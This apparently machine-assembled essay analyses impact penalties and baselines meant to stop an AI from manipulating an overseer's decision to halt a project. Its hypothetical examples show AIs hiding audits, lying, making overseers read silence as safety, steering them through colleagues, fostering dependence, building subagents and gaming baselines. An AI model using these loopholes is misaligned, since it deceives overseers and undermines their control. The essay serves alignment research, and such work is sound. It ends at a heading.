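The last two rows of the table show the drawback of this comparison. The AI misreads a log, raises the chance of a stop to 90%, and discovers its mistake on day 2. By then the overseer's false belief is part of the baseline, so the AI loses 20 points if it retracts and no further points if it says nothing. The open door in the gridworld example posed the same problem.

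Penalising influence in only one direction doesn't help much. Suppose the AI loses points only when it makes its overseers less likely to stop it. It would still be penalised for retracting a false alarm. It could retract a false reassurance without penalty, but it would gain nothing by doing so, and a correction usually takes some effort.

Refunding the original penalty when the AI undoes its effect would again reward the AI for talking the overseer out of a true report. The refund is equivalent to adding up the steps with their signs, +20 for the report and −20 for the retraction. The signed steps always add up to pₙ − p₀, the deviation from the inaction baseline.

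Krakovna's suggestion of restarting the inaction baseline when the AI completes its task works better if the task is complete only when an engineer confirms the fault. If delivering the report is enough to complete the task, the baseline restarts at 90% whether or not the fault exists, and retracting the report adds 20 points to the penalty, as before. If the AI must wait for the engineer's confirmation to complete the task and earn its reward, the comparison until then is with 70%, so an AI that finds its own mistake lowers its penalty by 20 points by retracting the report. After a true report, the confirmation moves the baseline to 90%, so the AI would be penalized for undoing what she has learned. This works only if the engineer checks for the fault before she decides.

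An uncorrected belief may also affect later decisions. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) suggests that people can absorb the content of AI-generated messages and form beliefs that "could persist well beyond a single decision point". If the overseer still believes in the imaginary fault when she reviews the next project, the stepwise baseline for that project will include her belief too.

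### Influence that takes effect later

Harms's one-minute comparison misses influence that works slowly. Suppose, in another version of the example, that the overseer plans to read the raw logs on day 2. On day 3, the chance that she stops the project will be 90% if she has read them and 70% if she hasn't. On day 1, the AI sends her such polished summaries that she decides to skip the logs.

A minute after reading the summaries, she is no more or less inclined to stop the project. On day 2 the AI does nothing and she leaves the logs closed. She would also leave them closed in that day's baseline, because she already trusts the summaries. The AI has lowered the chance of a stop by 20 percentage points without any penalty.

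The comparison works better when the AI uses her trust by speaking. Suppose it tells her on day 3 that the project is safe, and she believes it only because of the earlier summaries. The baseline includes her trust but not the statement, so the AI is penalized for the statement's whole effect. The comparison misses the effect of her trust when it changes what she does on her own while the AI stays silent.

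Looking further ahead in the world where the AI freezes doesn't close this gap, because the AI starts working again after a minute and sends the same summaries slightly late. She ends up at 70% in both worlds. To catch the effect, a designer needs rollouts in which the AI stays idle until day 3. These end at 70% with the summaries and 90% without them, so the AI loses 20 points on day 1.

But long rollouts bring back some of the problems that the freeze removed. The rollouts end at 70% with the filter and 30% without it, so the AI would lose 40 points for building something the overseer asked for. It would lose another 40 if it then repeated the contractor's lie, so it still has no reason to take his place. But it has a reason to refuse to build the filter unless the reward for building it is more than 40 points.

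The problem of the replacement AI can also return. Suppose the overseer would install the competitor's product within a day if the system were idle, and the product would bring her to 40% whatever she had heard before. Rollouts with and without the true report would then both end at 40%, so the report would appear to have had no effect.

Rollouts also require a model of how the overseer's mind changes over time. Krakovna and colleagues computed their baselines with a simulator of the gridworld, but nobody has such a simulator for a person. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested how well language models predict changes in people's beliefs, using 1,035 conversations between people and AI systems. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people. The models were also systematically miscalibrated.

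A rollout comparison may be somewhat easier than these figures suggest, because it needs only the difference between two predictions about the same person. If the model is wrong about how stubborn she is about the audit, the error may affect both branches and mostly cancel. An error about how she reacts to the AI won't cancel, and that reaction is what the penalty is meant to measure. Counting manipulative tactics is not a good substitute. *The Hidden Puppet Master* found that existing frameworks can identify such tactics, but that the tactics they identify don't track how far people's beliefs move.

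### Small steps add up

Suppose an AI deliberately lowers its chance of being stopped from 70% to 30% by making 40 remarks that each lower it by one percentage point. Whether the stepwise baseline catches this depends on how the designer treats the 40 separate deviations from doing nothing.

| Rule | One push of 40 points | 40 pushes of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all deviations | 40 | 40 |
| Ignore any deviation below 2 points | 40 | 0 |

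Almost everything an AI does will affect a person slightly, which is a reason to ignore effects below some threshold. But with comparisons every minute, a large effect can build up under even a very low threshold. A shift of 0.01 points per minute would add up to 43 points over three days (4,320 minutes).

Even without a threshold, Harms's own measure penalises a shift less when the AI makes it in small steps. For a small shift δ from a chance p, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is roughly δ²/(2p(1 − p)), so a shift half as large gets about a quarter of the score. Moving the overseer from 70% to 90% in one step gave a manipulation score of about 0.12, assuming she lost no power. If the AI instead moves her there in 20 steps of 1 percentage point, the scores add up to about 0.007. A designer who wants to discourage gradual persuasion should therefore use the plain difference in percentage points,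 which gives the same total however the AI divides the shift.

An evaluator who looks only at decisions can also miss the size of a step. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* recommends measuring how far people move towards or away from the AI's position, because someone can keep the same answer and become less sure of it. An overseer who goes from 70% to 55% sure that the project should be stopped would probably still stop it, but a small further push could change her decision.

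However, adding up the deviations penalises balanced discussion. Suppose the AI gives the overseer three reasons to stop the project and two to continue, alternating between them in separate messages, and each moves her by 10 points. She ends up 10 points more in favour of stopping, but the AI's penalty is 50. If it gave her only one reason to stop, she would end up in the same place and the penalty would be 10. The penalty would also be 10 if the AI put all five reasons in one message, because only the message's overall effect would be counted. The penalty for the same information therefore depends on how it is divided into steps.

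Harms suggested exploring a manipulation penalty spread over a longer period, so that an AI mainly serving the person as she is now would also care about not manipulating her past or future selves. He did not work out how much weight those other selves should get.

### When silence is an answer

Suppose the AI has found a serious fault, and the overseer asks directly whether it has found one. To calculate the penalty for the AI's answer, a designer must decide what "doing nothing" would have been, and a conversation has no obvious equivalent of a robot standing still. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2020 that treating inaction as switching the AI off is not straightforward when the environment has no built-in "do nothing" action. They left the choice of baseline to later work.

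If the AI doesn't reply, the overseer will draw some conclusion from that. Suppose she initially saw a 30% chance of a serious fault. She might expect an AI to ignore half of such questions if it has found a fault, and one in twenty if it has found nothing. Silence then raises her estimate to 0.15/0.185, or about 81%. If she instead took silence as a sign that all was well, as in the earlier example of an AI that kept quiet, her estimate would fall to about 4%. If an automatic notice told her that the system had gone down for unrelated reasons, her estimate would stay at 30%.

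The table shows the deviation in her estimate, assuming she fully believes whatever answer she gets.

| Answer | Silence suggests a fault (81%) | Silence suggests all is well (4%) | Outage notice (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truthful "yes" | 19 points | 96 points | 70 points |
| A false "no" | 81 points | 4 points | 30 points |

The penalty for the same truthful answer can be 19 points or 96, depending on how the overseer would have interpreted silence. If silence would have reassured her, the lie gets almost no penalty. The truth still gets a larger penalty than the lie when the baseline is the outage notice, which seems neutral, because she thought a fault was unlikely and the truth surprises her more.

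Harms's freeze doesn't settle which column applies. The coin toss has nothing to do with the fault, so in principle the overseer should learn nothing about the fault from the silence that follows. But she would never guess that something so rare had happened, and would interpret the silence as she usually does. That gives the AI a further reason to care about what she has come to expect from its silences. Experimenters can avoid leaving a question unanswered by giving the comparison group something else to use, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* did with flip cards, but a baseline for an AI mid-conversation has to account for the unanswered question.

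As with the car on the winding road, a designer could replace silence with a more sensible default action. For a factual question, the default could be a plain, truthful answer. The AI would then get no penalty for its "yes" and a 100-point penalty for a false "no". Someone would have to specify the truthful answer in advance or be able to check it afterwards, which is realistic for the result of a particular test. But if the overseer asks whether she should stop the project, no such answer is available. A designer who supplied one would be choosing which way the AI may push her without a penalty.

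## Can an AI change the situation from which the baseline is computed?

The stepwise baseline starts from the state of the world when the AI acts, which the AI's earlier actions helped to create. This allows baseline gaming, in which the AI changes the baseline so that a large effect scores as a small one. Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) gives an example in which an AI is rewarded for driving along a straight road to point B. Once the AI has accelerated, the car keeps its speed if the AI does nothing, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. As with the open door, the AI receives the whole penalty when it sets the harm in motion, here by accelerating. After that, it loses nothing more by driving on and would probably lose points by braking.

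If an overseer expects to hear about problems, an AI can greatly change her decision by doing nothing. Side-effect researchers worked on the general version of this problem in 2020, largely in an online exchange between Krakovna and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They studied robots and buttons, and only part of what they found applies to an overseer.

### Giving up options to lower the penalty

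Armstrong argued that these penalties make an AI time-inconsistent, meaning that its preferences now differ from those it will have later. In his gridworld, the AI earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The deviation measure is how easily the AI could reach a red button if it tried, compared with the baseline. The AI has no use for the red button, but the short route to the blue one runs close to it, so the AI loses points by going that way. A long detour avoids the penalty. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) points out that the AI can do better still by first disabling its own ability to turn while walking. It can then take the short route without being able to reach the red button. The AI therefore has a reason to restrict its later self, even though that later self would never have used the red button.

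The argument applies to all three baselines. With the initial-state and ordinary inaction baselines, the AI in the comparison stays where it began, and the real AI still gains by limiting what it could do. One reader replied that the fault appears whenever reaching the goal also makes the AI better at something the penalty tracks. He didn't think this was always bad, because designers often want an AI that gains only the narrow powers its job requires.

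In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong traced the inconsistency to deviation measures that depend on the best the AI could do with its own future options. If the measure depends only on the state of the world, the penalty is an ordinary reward function and the AI has no reason to restrict its own future actions, even if the baseline changes at every step. He called this only "kinda" true, because an AI can also put itself in a state where some of its actions no longer work, which is mathematically almost the same as removing them.

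The chance that an overseer stops a project is a fact about her, so a penalty based on it mostly avoids this problem. The problem would return if designers tried to limit the AI's power over her. Suppose the AI is penalized according to how much it could influence her if it tried. It could lower the penalty by disabling its ability to message her during the last week before she decides. It would then have less power to mislead her, but it also couldn't warn her about a fault it found that week.

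A comment on the same post considers who calculates the penalty. An outside calculator could ignore any restrictions the AI places on itself. But if the AI can report these restrictions to the calculator, it can also send other messages, such as a promise to always follow the plan with the lowest penalty. If the calculator relied on that promise, it would leave high-penalty actions out of its calculation. If the calculator is a person, which the comment doesn't say, the AI has a reason to win that person's trust.

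### Building another AI to do the work

Armstrong's other argument concerns subagents, which are AIs that the first AI builds. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he imagines an AI that builds a subagent with the same goal and then does nothing forever. Because the first AI does nothing, the actual state always matches the stepwise baseline and the penalty is zero. The subagent can pursue the goal without restriction, as long as it leaves the first AI able to do nothing.

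Krakovna replied that this was a case of delayed effects, which a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses anyway. With rollouts, the AI is penalized for building the subagent because the world with the subagent differs from the world without it. The subagent in Armstrong's example avoided a penalty partly because the deviation measure counted only whether the first AI pressed a certain button. A designer could choose a measure that includes what the subagent does.

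Armstrong objected that this would require a general account of what a subagent is, which he thought impossible. Krakovna answered that a designer only needs to recognise the state before the subagent exists. Armstrong also objected that a penalty for building a subagent is not enough. Designers set the penalty's weight low enough for the AI to do something useful, and the single penalty for building a subagent might be lower than the penalties for any safe way of doing the job.

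Krakovna agreed that the AI could gain this way. Building a subagent in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts at that moment. On the winding road, for instance, the stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises every turn of the wheel, while the inaction baseline can leave those turns unpenalised. She called this a general issue with rollouts that still needed fixing.

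In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong tried to show that a subagent could get around the rollouts too, and Krakovna wrote that she didn't understand how. His trick needs a subagent that behaves well in the imagined world and acts freely in the real one. In his full write-up, he conceded that this fails in the most important case, where the rollouts assume that the first AI does nothing and it really does nothing. The subagent then can't tell the two worlds apart.

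The remaining loophole depends on the deviation measure. Under an inaction baseline, a subagent gives an AI no advantage if the measure concerns the state of the world. A subagent does help an AI get around a limit on the AI's own gain in power, because the subagent's power doesn't count toward the limit.

### Announcing that silence means safety

The structure of the argument also applies when a human reads meaning into an AI's silence, though nobody in that exchange discussed this case. Without the AI, the overseer would reach a 70% chance of stopping the project. In this invented version, the AI announces on day 0 that it will report any fault it finds. She comes to rely on this, so if she has heard nothing by day 3, she takes the silence as good news and the chance falls to 30%. A report on day 3 would raise the chance to 90%, with or without the announcement.

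| What the AI does | Chance that she stops the project | Stepwise penalty without rollouts | Stepwise penalty with rollouts to day 3 | Inaction penalty on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a fault, with no announcement | 90% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Makes the announcement, then reports a fault | 90% | 60 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 20 |
| Makes the announcement, then hides a fault | 30% | 0 | 40 + 0 = 40 | 40 |
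| Makes the announcement, then finds no fault and says nothing | 30% | 0 | 40 + 0 = 40 | 40 |

Without rollouts, the AI can hide the fault without penalty. The announcement doesn't change how inclined the overseer is to stop the project on day 0, and on day 3 the AI acts exactly as it does in the baseline.

A rollout from day 0 catches this. She ends up at 30% if the AI makes the announcement and then does nothing, and at 70% if it does nothing at all. The AI therefore loses 40 points for the announcement, much as Krakovna's reply would penalize it for building a subagent.

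This holds for any preparation, however elaborate. As before, let pₖ be the chance of a stop if the AI does nothing more after its k-th action. Then

|p₁ − p₀| + |p₂ − p₁| + … + |pₙ − pₙ₋₁| ≥ |pₙ − p₀|

An AI can't reduce the penalty for a large shift by setting up the shift in advance, provided that designers apply the penalty from the AI's first action, run every rollout until the overseer decides, and predict her behavior correctly.

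But in the rollout, the AI is certain to break its promise. An AI that keeps its promise loses 40 points on day 0 and another 60 for the report, because by then her default is 30%. That makes 100 points in all, while an AI that hides the fault loses 40. If the AI had promised nothing, it would have lost 20 points for reporting honestly. The AI therefore has a reason not to make the promise, and a reason to break it once made. The same is true of the car approaching the red light, which is penalized early for the collision and again if it brakes.

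The ordinary inaction baseline ranks the honest report (20 points) above the hidden fault (40 points). But it gives the same 40 points to an AI that hides a fault and to one that has nothing to report.

The rollouts also have to assume the same kind of inaction as the rest of the comparison. Suppose the designers compare each action with silence, but their rollouts assume that the AI keeps sending routine status reports. The announcement then looks harmless, because in the rollout the overseer gets a report on day 3 and has no silence to interpret. In reality the AI says nothing that day, and this incurs no penalty because silence is the default action. This resembles the case in which Armstrong's subagent did escape because it could tell the imagined world from the real one.

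### When the convention is already in place

Suppose the overseer sets the convention herself. Before the AI starts, she tells it to report any fault it finds and says she will otherwise assume there isn't one. Both branches of every comparison now include her instruction. If the AI had done nothing from the start, she would still have ended up at 30%. The AI therefore loses nothing by hiding a fault, either with or without rollouts or under the inaction baseline. It loses 60 points by reporting the fault, three times as much as it would without the convention.

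The same thing happens if the AI made its announcement before the penalty began, perhaps during a trial period, or if an earlier version of the system earned a reputation for reporting everything. Unlike a gridworld episode, a working relationship between an overseer and an AI has no obvious first step, so the designers have to choose where the comparison starts, and the penalty does not cover anything that happened before that point.

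They could move the baseline's starting point back to a world in which nobody ever turned on the AI, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's early version of the inaction baseline. Without the AI, the overseer cannot take its silence as evidence and reaches 70%, so hiding the fault again counts as a 40-point deviation. But she might well have bought a different AI instead, and the baseline would then include that AI's influence.

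### Dependence on the AI's advice

An AI can shift the baseline just by being useful. Suppose it has summarised every document accurately for a year, and the overseer has stopped reading the originals. When a colleague's audit arrives, the overseer won't open it unless the AI mentions it. If the AI says nothing, her estimate stays at 50% instead of rising to 70%.

Under the stepwise baseline, the AI receives no penalty for ignoring both the audit and the fault. If it reports the fault, she moves from 50% to 90% and the AI receives a 40-point penalty. The penalty would have been only 20 points if she still read audits herself. Her dependence therefore doubles the penalty for telling her something she needs to know.

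Rollouts during the year would catch some of this. In the early ones, she would go back to the originals if the AI fell idle, so the first months of summaries would incur almost no penalty. The penalty would fall on summaries that came too late for her to recover the habit before the audit. These penalties would total at least 20 points, but only if the rollouts extended to the audit, which nobody knew was coming. Naiff and Goel identify the length of the rollouts as a general difficulty for the method.

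The inaction baseline compares the overseer with someone who never had the summaries, so the AI gains by getting her to read audits again. Most people would welcome this kind of offsetting. But if she delegated the reading deliberately, to have time for other work, the AI would be undoing her own choice. A shifted baseline shows that she has come to depend on the AI, but not whether she agreed to that or whether the AI encouraged her dependence in order to use it later.

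### Influence through another adviser

One human counterpart to the subagent appears in the literature. Naiff and Goel regard subagents as a symptom of a more general issue, and say that an AI could instead convince a human to do its bidding. They compare this to the AI-boxing problem, the worry that an AI confined to a restricted channel might persuade someone to let it out. They don't develop the case or apply it to overseers.

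Suppose the AI briefs a colleague on day 1, he argues the AI's case to the overseer on day 3, and the AI does nothing further. The AI escapes the penalty unless rollouts are used, in which case it loses points for the briefing according to how far the colleague is likely to move the overseer. This works because the deviation measure is based on her decision, regardless of who speaks to her. An evaluator who examined only the AI's own messages to her would miss the influence, much as Armstrong's power limits missed the subagent.

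Krakovna's concession also applies here. In the earlier example of a balanced discussion, the AI received a 50-point penalty for five separate messages, although they moved the overseer only 10 points overall. If the AI instead gives all five reasons to the colleague and he passes them on one at a time, the rollout at the briefing compares only the final outcomes, and the penalty is 10 points. The overseer hears the same arguments in the same order, but the AI's penalty is 40 points lower because it didn't deliver them itself. A stepwise penalty thus rewards an AI for working through intermediaries, which makes its influence harder for the overseer to recognise.

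Unlike a subagent, which does what its builder programmed it to do, a colleague can check the AI's claims and refuse to repeat them. One reader of Armstrong's full write-up asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, and answered that it depends on many things, including Carl's age. Another reader called responsibility a red herring in measuring impact. That may be right for vases, but it is harder to accept for manipulation. If the colleague asks the AI a question, gets a true answer and decides for himself to raise it with the overseer, the AI still loses points for the predictable result.

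### When other people move the baseline

People who know the rule can also change the baseline, and the overseer could do so to protect herself. Suppose she announces that she will stop the project unless she hears from the AI by day 3. If the AI does nothing, she will almost certainly stop the project, so the AI can no longer keep it going by staying silent. If the AI reports a fault and this leaves her 90% likely to stop, its penalty is at most about 10 points. A false all-clear that lowers the probability to 30% brings a penalty of about 70. But an honest all-clear brings the same penalty, so she would have to reward the AI generously for clearing a sound project.

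The contractor who wants the project to continue can use the rule against her. Under the stepwise baseline, he only has to speak before the AI does. Once his lie has brought her down to 30%, that becomes the default, and an AI that talks her back up to 70% is penalized 40 points. He could also assure her that the AI always reports faults, which sets up the convention about silence without the AI doing anything. In both cases he influences her, and the AI is penalized for correcting the effect.

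These cases are invented, but economics has a related problem. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator who estimates an agent's profile from its choices and sets incentives based on that estimate. An agent can act as though it had a different profile. It loses something by making choices that don't suit it, but gains if the regulator's estimate changes in a way that improves its incentives. The contractor makes a similar calculation, and so might an overseer who knows that designers are recording her decisions to predict what she would do without the AI. If she acts more cautious than she is, the predicted chance of a stop goes up.

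### Fixing the comparison in advance

Rollouts handle announcements and subagents well when they cover the whole period, but they give the AI another reason to manage people. In an online discussion of an early impact penalty, one participant pointed out that an AI penalized for people's reactions to its actions has an incentive to constrain those reactions beforehand. An overseer's reactions matter more than most people's. If the AI gets her to agree on day 0 not to order the second audit that its report prompted in the earlier example, the report brings her to 90% instead of 97%, and the AI's penalty falls from 27 points to 20. The agreement adds no penalty, because a rollout from day 0 assumes that no report will follow.

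Krakovna's 2020 post also mentions calculating a single penalty at the start. Designers would predict what happens if the AI follows its whole plan and compare this with what happens if it does nothing. The AI's actions can't change the baseline because the comparison is made before it acts. In the announcement example, a plan to hide the fault loses 40 points and a plan to report it loses 20, so the worse plan gets the larger penalty. This method needs a more complete model than rollouts do, because designers have to predict the results of everything the AI will do, not just of inaction.

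This method also brings back offsetting, because it doesn't penalize a plan to report the fault and then talk the overseer out of it. It also doesn't address conventions that were in place before the prediction. Designers choosing between this method and the stepwise baseline therefore have to decide which method's weaknesses they would rather accept.

The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues removes any reward for steering the overseer's views. An AI trained on it would gain nothing on day 0 from the trust its announcement creates, so it would have no motive to shift the baseline. But Farquhar and colleagues report that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the effects needed to calculate the objective. Designers would have to get those effects from a model of the overseer and trust the model's assumptions.

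### Using a model the AI can't affect

If the comparison has to come from a model, the AI should not be able to influence it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for an AI that learns its goal from people while already acting on what it has learned. Human feedback then becomes something the AI can optimise. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue. Being a banker is worth 10 to the child and being a doctor is worth 1. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

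A learning process is unriggable if nothing the learner does changes the expected result, and uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts about the world. If a child asks a parent a question and both parents would give the same answer, the child can only discover that answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. An AI can still influence an unriggable process to its advantage. Suppose an AI is about to play chess and will be rewarded for winning, with a coin toss to decide whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it will be rewarded for losing. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the AI reverses the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

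A baseline for overseers could fail in the same way. Suppose half of all projects are faulty, and that without the AI an overseer would stop 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones, or 50% overall. An AI that praised the faulty projects and cast doubt on the sound ones could reverse the two figures and leave the overall rate at 50%. Designers who checked only the overall rate would find no influence, so they need case-by-case predictions that the AI can't alter.

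Armstrong and colleagues also give a counterfactual method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. In principle, designers could treat the overseer's baseline the same way, as a fact to discover. But Naiff and Goel expect that in practice both the baseline and the deviation from it will come from the AI's own model of the world. They warn that this gives the AI an incentive to distort the model until its effects look small, and they found little research on this problem.

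A separate model of the overseer, which designers build before deployment and keep out of the AI's reach, would remove the AI's incentive to change the baseline. But the model describes an overseer who has never worked with the AI, and it becomes less accurate as her job and projects change. If designers update it with her recent decisions, they also bring in any influence the AI has had on her. To update it without that influence, they would need some overseers who keep making similar decisions without the AI.

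## Can a definition avoid comparing the overseer's view with a baseline?

Predicting what an overseer would think without an AI gets harder the longer she works with it. Some researchers have therefore looked for definitions that don't measure how far her view has moved. One approach removes the AI's reason to influence her. Others examine what she can achieve, whether her decision still reflects her goals, or whether she asks for a shutdown when she should. Most of these definitions still compare the AI's behaviour with some alternative, but in some of them a poor choice of alternative does less harm than in the penalties.

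### Taking away the reward for influence

The path-specific objective changes which consequences of an action earn reward, without adding a penalty. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for delicate states, which are easy to harm by deliberate influence and hard to write a reward for. Political beliefs are one example. There may be no defensible ranking of people's political views, and even if there is one, designers may not trust themselves to describe it.

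The aim is an AI with no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state. Suppose the AI follows its best plan, but the delicate state develops as if the AI had done something else. If this changes the plan's expected score, the AI has such an incentive.

The objective removes the incentive by making this substitution every time it scores an action. Write Z for the delicate state, a for the action under consideration and ā for a default action. Then

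score(a) = expected reward if the AI takes action a, but Z develops as it would have after ā

The AI still gets credit for whatever its action achieves by other routes.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that gets more reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short route beside a river, and the AI can push the person into the water. In this example, the delicate state is the person's position.

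| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | 1 point, and the game ends | 1 point, and the game ends |
| Take the short route | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the game ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, 0 points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary AI barges, then takes the short route and earns 10 points. The path-specific calculation assumes the person stays on the path whatever the AI does. Under that assumption, barging earns nothing and the short route is still blocked, so the AI takes the long route for 1 point.

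If the person is already in the river, the calculation assumes they stay there, and the AI takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an AI that acted at random one time in ten and so sometimes barged by accident. They scored it with an extra 11-point penalty for barging, a penalty that was not part of its objective. It averaged 0.9 points, compared with −1 for the ordinary AI.

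An AI that lost points for departing from the starting state would have had a reason to pull the person out if the game had allowed it. The path-specific AI won't push anyone in to clear the path, but it also has no reason to undo an accident.

### Hiding the audit no longer pays

The same calculation applies to the overseer deciding whether to stop a project. Suppose the AI earns 10 points if the project continues and 1 point for delivering its report of a fault. Her decision is the delicate state and doing nothing is the default, so the path-specific score always uses a 70% chance that she stops the project.

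| What the AI does | Actual chance that she stops the project | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 3 | 3 |
| Hides the audit | 50% | 5 | 3 |
| Reports the fault | 90% | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Reports the fault, then reassures her | 70% | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The AI does best under the ordinary score by hiding the audit, but under the path-specific score it gains nothing by hiding the audit or by talking the overseer out of a true report. Interference and offsetting both depended on a reward for bringing her view closer to some value, which this objective lacks.

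It also handles mistakes better than the stepwise-inaction penalty does. If the AI has reported a fault that doesn't exist, it loses 20 points under the stepwise penalty for retracting the report. Here the only deterrent is the effort of writing the retraction, so even a small reward for accuracy is enough to make the AI correct itself.

### A default action is still necessary

Designers have to specify how the delicate state would develop after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate this: simulating a policy the designers trust, applying a rule for how the state usually changes, or holding the state fixed, for instance at its starting value. Simulating a trusted policy resembles a stepwise-inaction baseline with a rollout, and holding the state at its starting value is an initial-state baseline.

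But a mistake in the baseline has different consequences in the path-specific objective. Suppose the AI can order equipment for the project's next phase. Ordering earns 10 points if the project continues and loses 10 if the overseer stops it. With a 70% chance of a stop, ordering has an expected value of −4. If the designers wrongly put the chance at 30%, the expected value is +4 and the AI wastes money on equipment. The error leads to bad planning but gives the AI no reason to change the overseer's mind, whereas in a penalty it would have rewarded the AI for moving her chance of stopping the project towards 30%.

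This holds only if the AI can't affect the value that designers fill in, even indirectly.

### The stability assumption

An AI may influence someone even when it has no reason to. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives clumsy or rough handling. They think political views may be like this, because most people can think critically even while others try to sway them in many directions.

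An overseer's view of a project may be less stable, especially if most of her information comes from the AI. Suppose the designers also give the AI half a point for a short briefing, which it can earn by leaving out the audit. Leaving it out raises the path-specific score from 3 to 3.5, so the AI does. It does this to shorten the briefing, not to keep her from stopping the project, but she is just as badly informed either way.

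Farquhar and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated recommender system. Users clicked on articles and, by assumption, became more interested in the topics the system showed them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but left the system free to win their loyalty with good recommendations. They compared three path-specific versions, which held preferences at their starting values, let them develop as they would under random recommendations, or assumed that each user would come to like their favourite topic slightly more.

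All three versions slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and the one with random recommendations did slightly better than the others. But preferences still drifted, somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random. An accurate system shows people more of what they already like, which strengthens those tastes whether or not the system gains from the change.

With this objective, most of the difficulty therefore lies in justifying the assumption of stability. Designers can disprove stability by finding one ordinary behaviour with bad results, but Farquhar and colleagues say that proving it seems hard. They regard stability as a matter of degree that depends on the case.

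### Planning for both answers

One relative of this objective needs no default action for the overseer. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, tells the AI to plan for both possible instructions. As Carey and Everitt write it, the AI maximises

expected task reward if she lets it continue + expected shutdown reward if she asks it to stop

The calculation imposes each instruction in turn, so nobody has to predict which one the overseer would give without the AI. The designer sets the weight of each case, and the AI can't change those weights. Since the AI has to do well in both cases, it also avoids building subagents that would keep running after a shutdown.

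Carey and Everitt show how causal indifference can fail. In their example, a person wants the AI shut down half the time and, if left alone, asks for a shutdown exactly when she wants one. If the AI manipulates her, she may fail to ask. The AI gets slightly more reward when it manipulates her, whatever she then asks for, so a causally indifferent AI manipulates her and obeys the resulting instruction. Her average benefit is −1/4, which is worse than shutting the AI down.

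Causal indifference also gives the AI no incentive to inform the overseer properly. To prove that causal indifference is safe, Carey and Everitt have to assume that an AI with no interest in her instruction will leave her able to give the right one. This assumption plays much the same role as stability.

### Comparing what she can achieve

In its simplest form, non-obstruction requires that switching on the AI leave the overseer at least as able to achieve each of a wide range of goals as she would be if it stayed off. The range matters because nobody knows exactly which goals she has, and she may change her mind.

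Suppose the project has a real but harmless fault. One possible overseer wants to stop any project with a fault, while another wants to stop only dangerous ones. The table gives made-up probabilities that each overseer makes the decision that fits her goal.

| What the AI does | Wants to stop any faulty project | Wants to stop only dangerous projects |
|---|---|---|
| Stays off | 70% | 60% |
| Describes the fault accurately | 90% | 90% |
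| Exaggerates the fault | 99% | 10% |
| Says there is no fault | 30% | 95% |
| Describes the fault, then cancels the effect | 70% | 60% |

The accurate description helps both overseers. The exaggeration and the false denial each obstruct one of them, so the test catches both lies. The penalties on her chance of stopping couldn't do this, because they scored a true report the same as an equally convincing false one.

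The baseline is what she could achieve with the AI off, so the earlier problem of a replacement AI remains. If she would otherwise install a competitor's misleading product, an AI that misleads her slightly less passes the test. The AI also passes if it reports the fault and then cancels the effect, or if it finds the fault and says nothing. The test doesn't reward either behavior, but it allows both because it only requires that she can do as well as she could without the AI.

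Carey and Everitt credit the idea to Alexander Turner, whose earlier work introduced the stepwise-inaction baseline. Their formal version changes the comparison slightly by requiring that, for each goal, the expected result of the AI's behaviour be at least as good as the result if it shuts down. Unlike a world in which nobody switched the AI on, the shutdown scenario includes whatever the AI did beforehand. An AI can therefore pass by making itself so indispensable that switching it off would be a disaster. The stepwise baseline has the same weakness compared with the inaction baseline.

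Both versions also require designers to predict how she would behave with goals she doesn't have, and a record of her actual decisions provides little evidence of that.

### Does her decision still depend on her goals?

Another test compares possible overseers with each other. If an overseer who cares most about safety and one who cares most about the deadline would make the same decision after talking with the AI, the AI may have made the decision for them.

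Suppose the measure is the difference between their chances of stopping the project, again with invented figures.

| What the AI tells her | Cares most about safety | Cares most about the deadline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balanced summary | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Overwhelming false reassurance | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Milder false reassurance | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| A true warning that the building may collapse | 99% | 99% | 0 points |

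The measure needs no record of her earlier view and no prediction of her view without the AI. It flags the overwhelming reassurance, but it also flags the true warning, because people with different goals should agree when the facts leave only one sensible choice. It misses the milder reassurance, which lowers both chances by 20 points and so leaves the difference between them unchanged.

A designer could correct for the warning by asking how much the overseer's decision should depend on her goals, given the facts. To answer that, someone has to know the facts and predict what each overseer would do if she were well informed, and that prediction is another baseline.

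The test also has to specify which goals count as the overseer's own. Suppose the AI turns a safety-minded overseer into one who cares only about the deadline. Her decision then depends entirely on her goals, but the AI gave her those goals. The test could catch this by using the goals she had before she met the AI. But that is an initial-state baseline, so it would also penalize the AI whenever she changed her goals for good reasons.

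### Asking for shutdown at the right time

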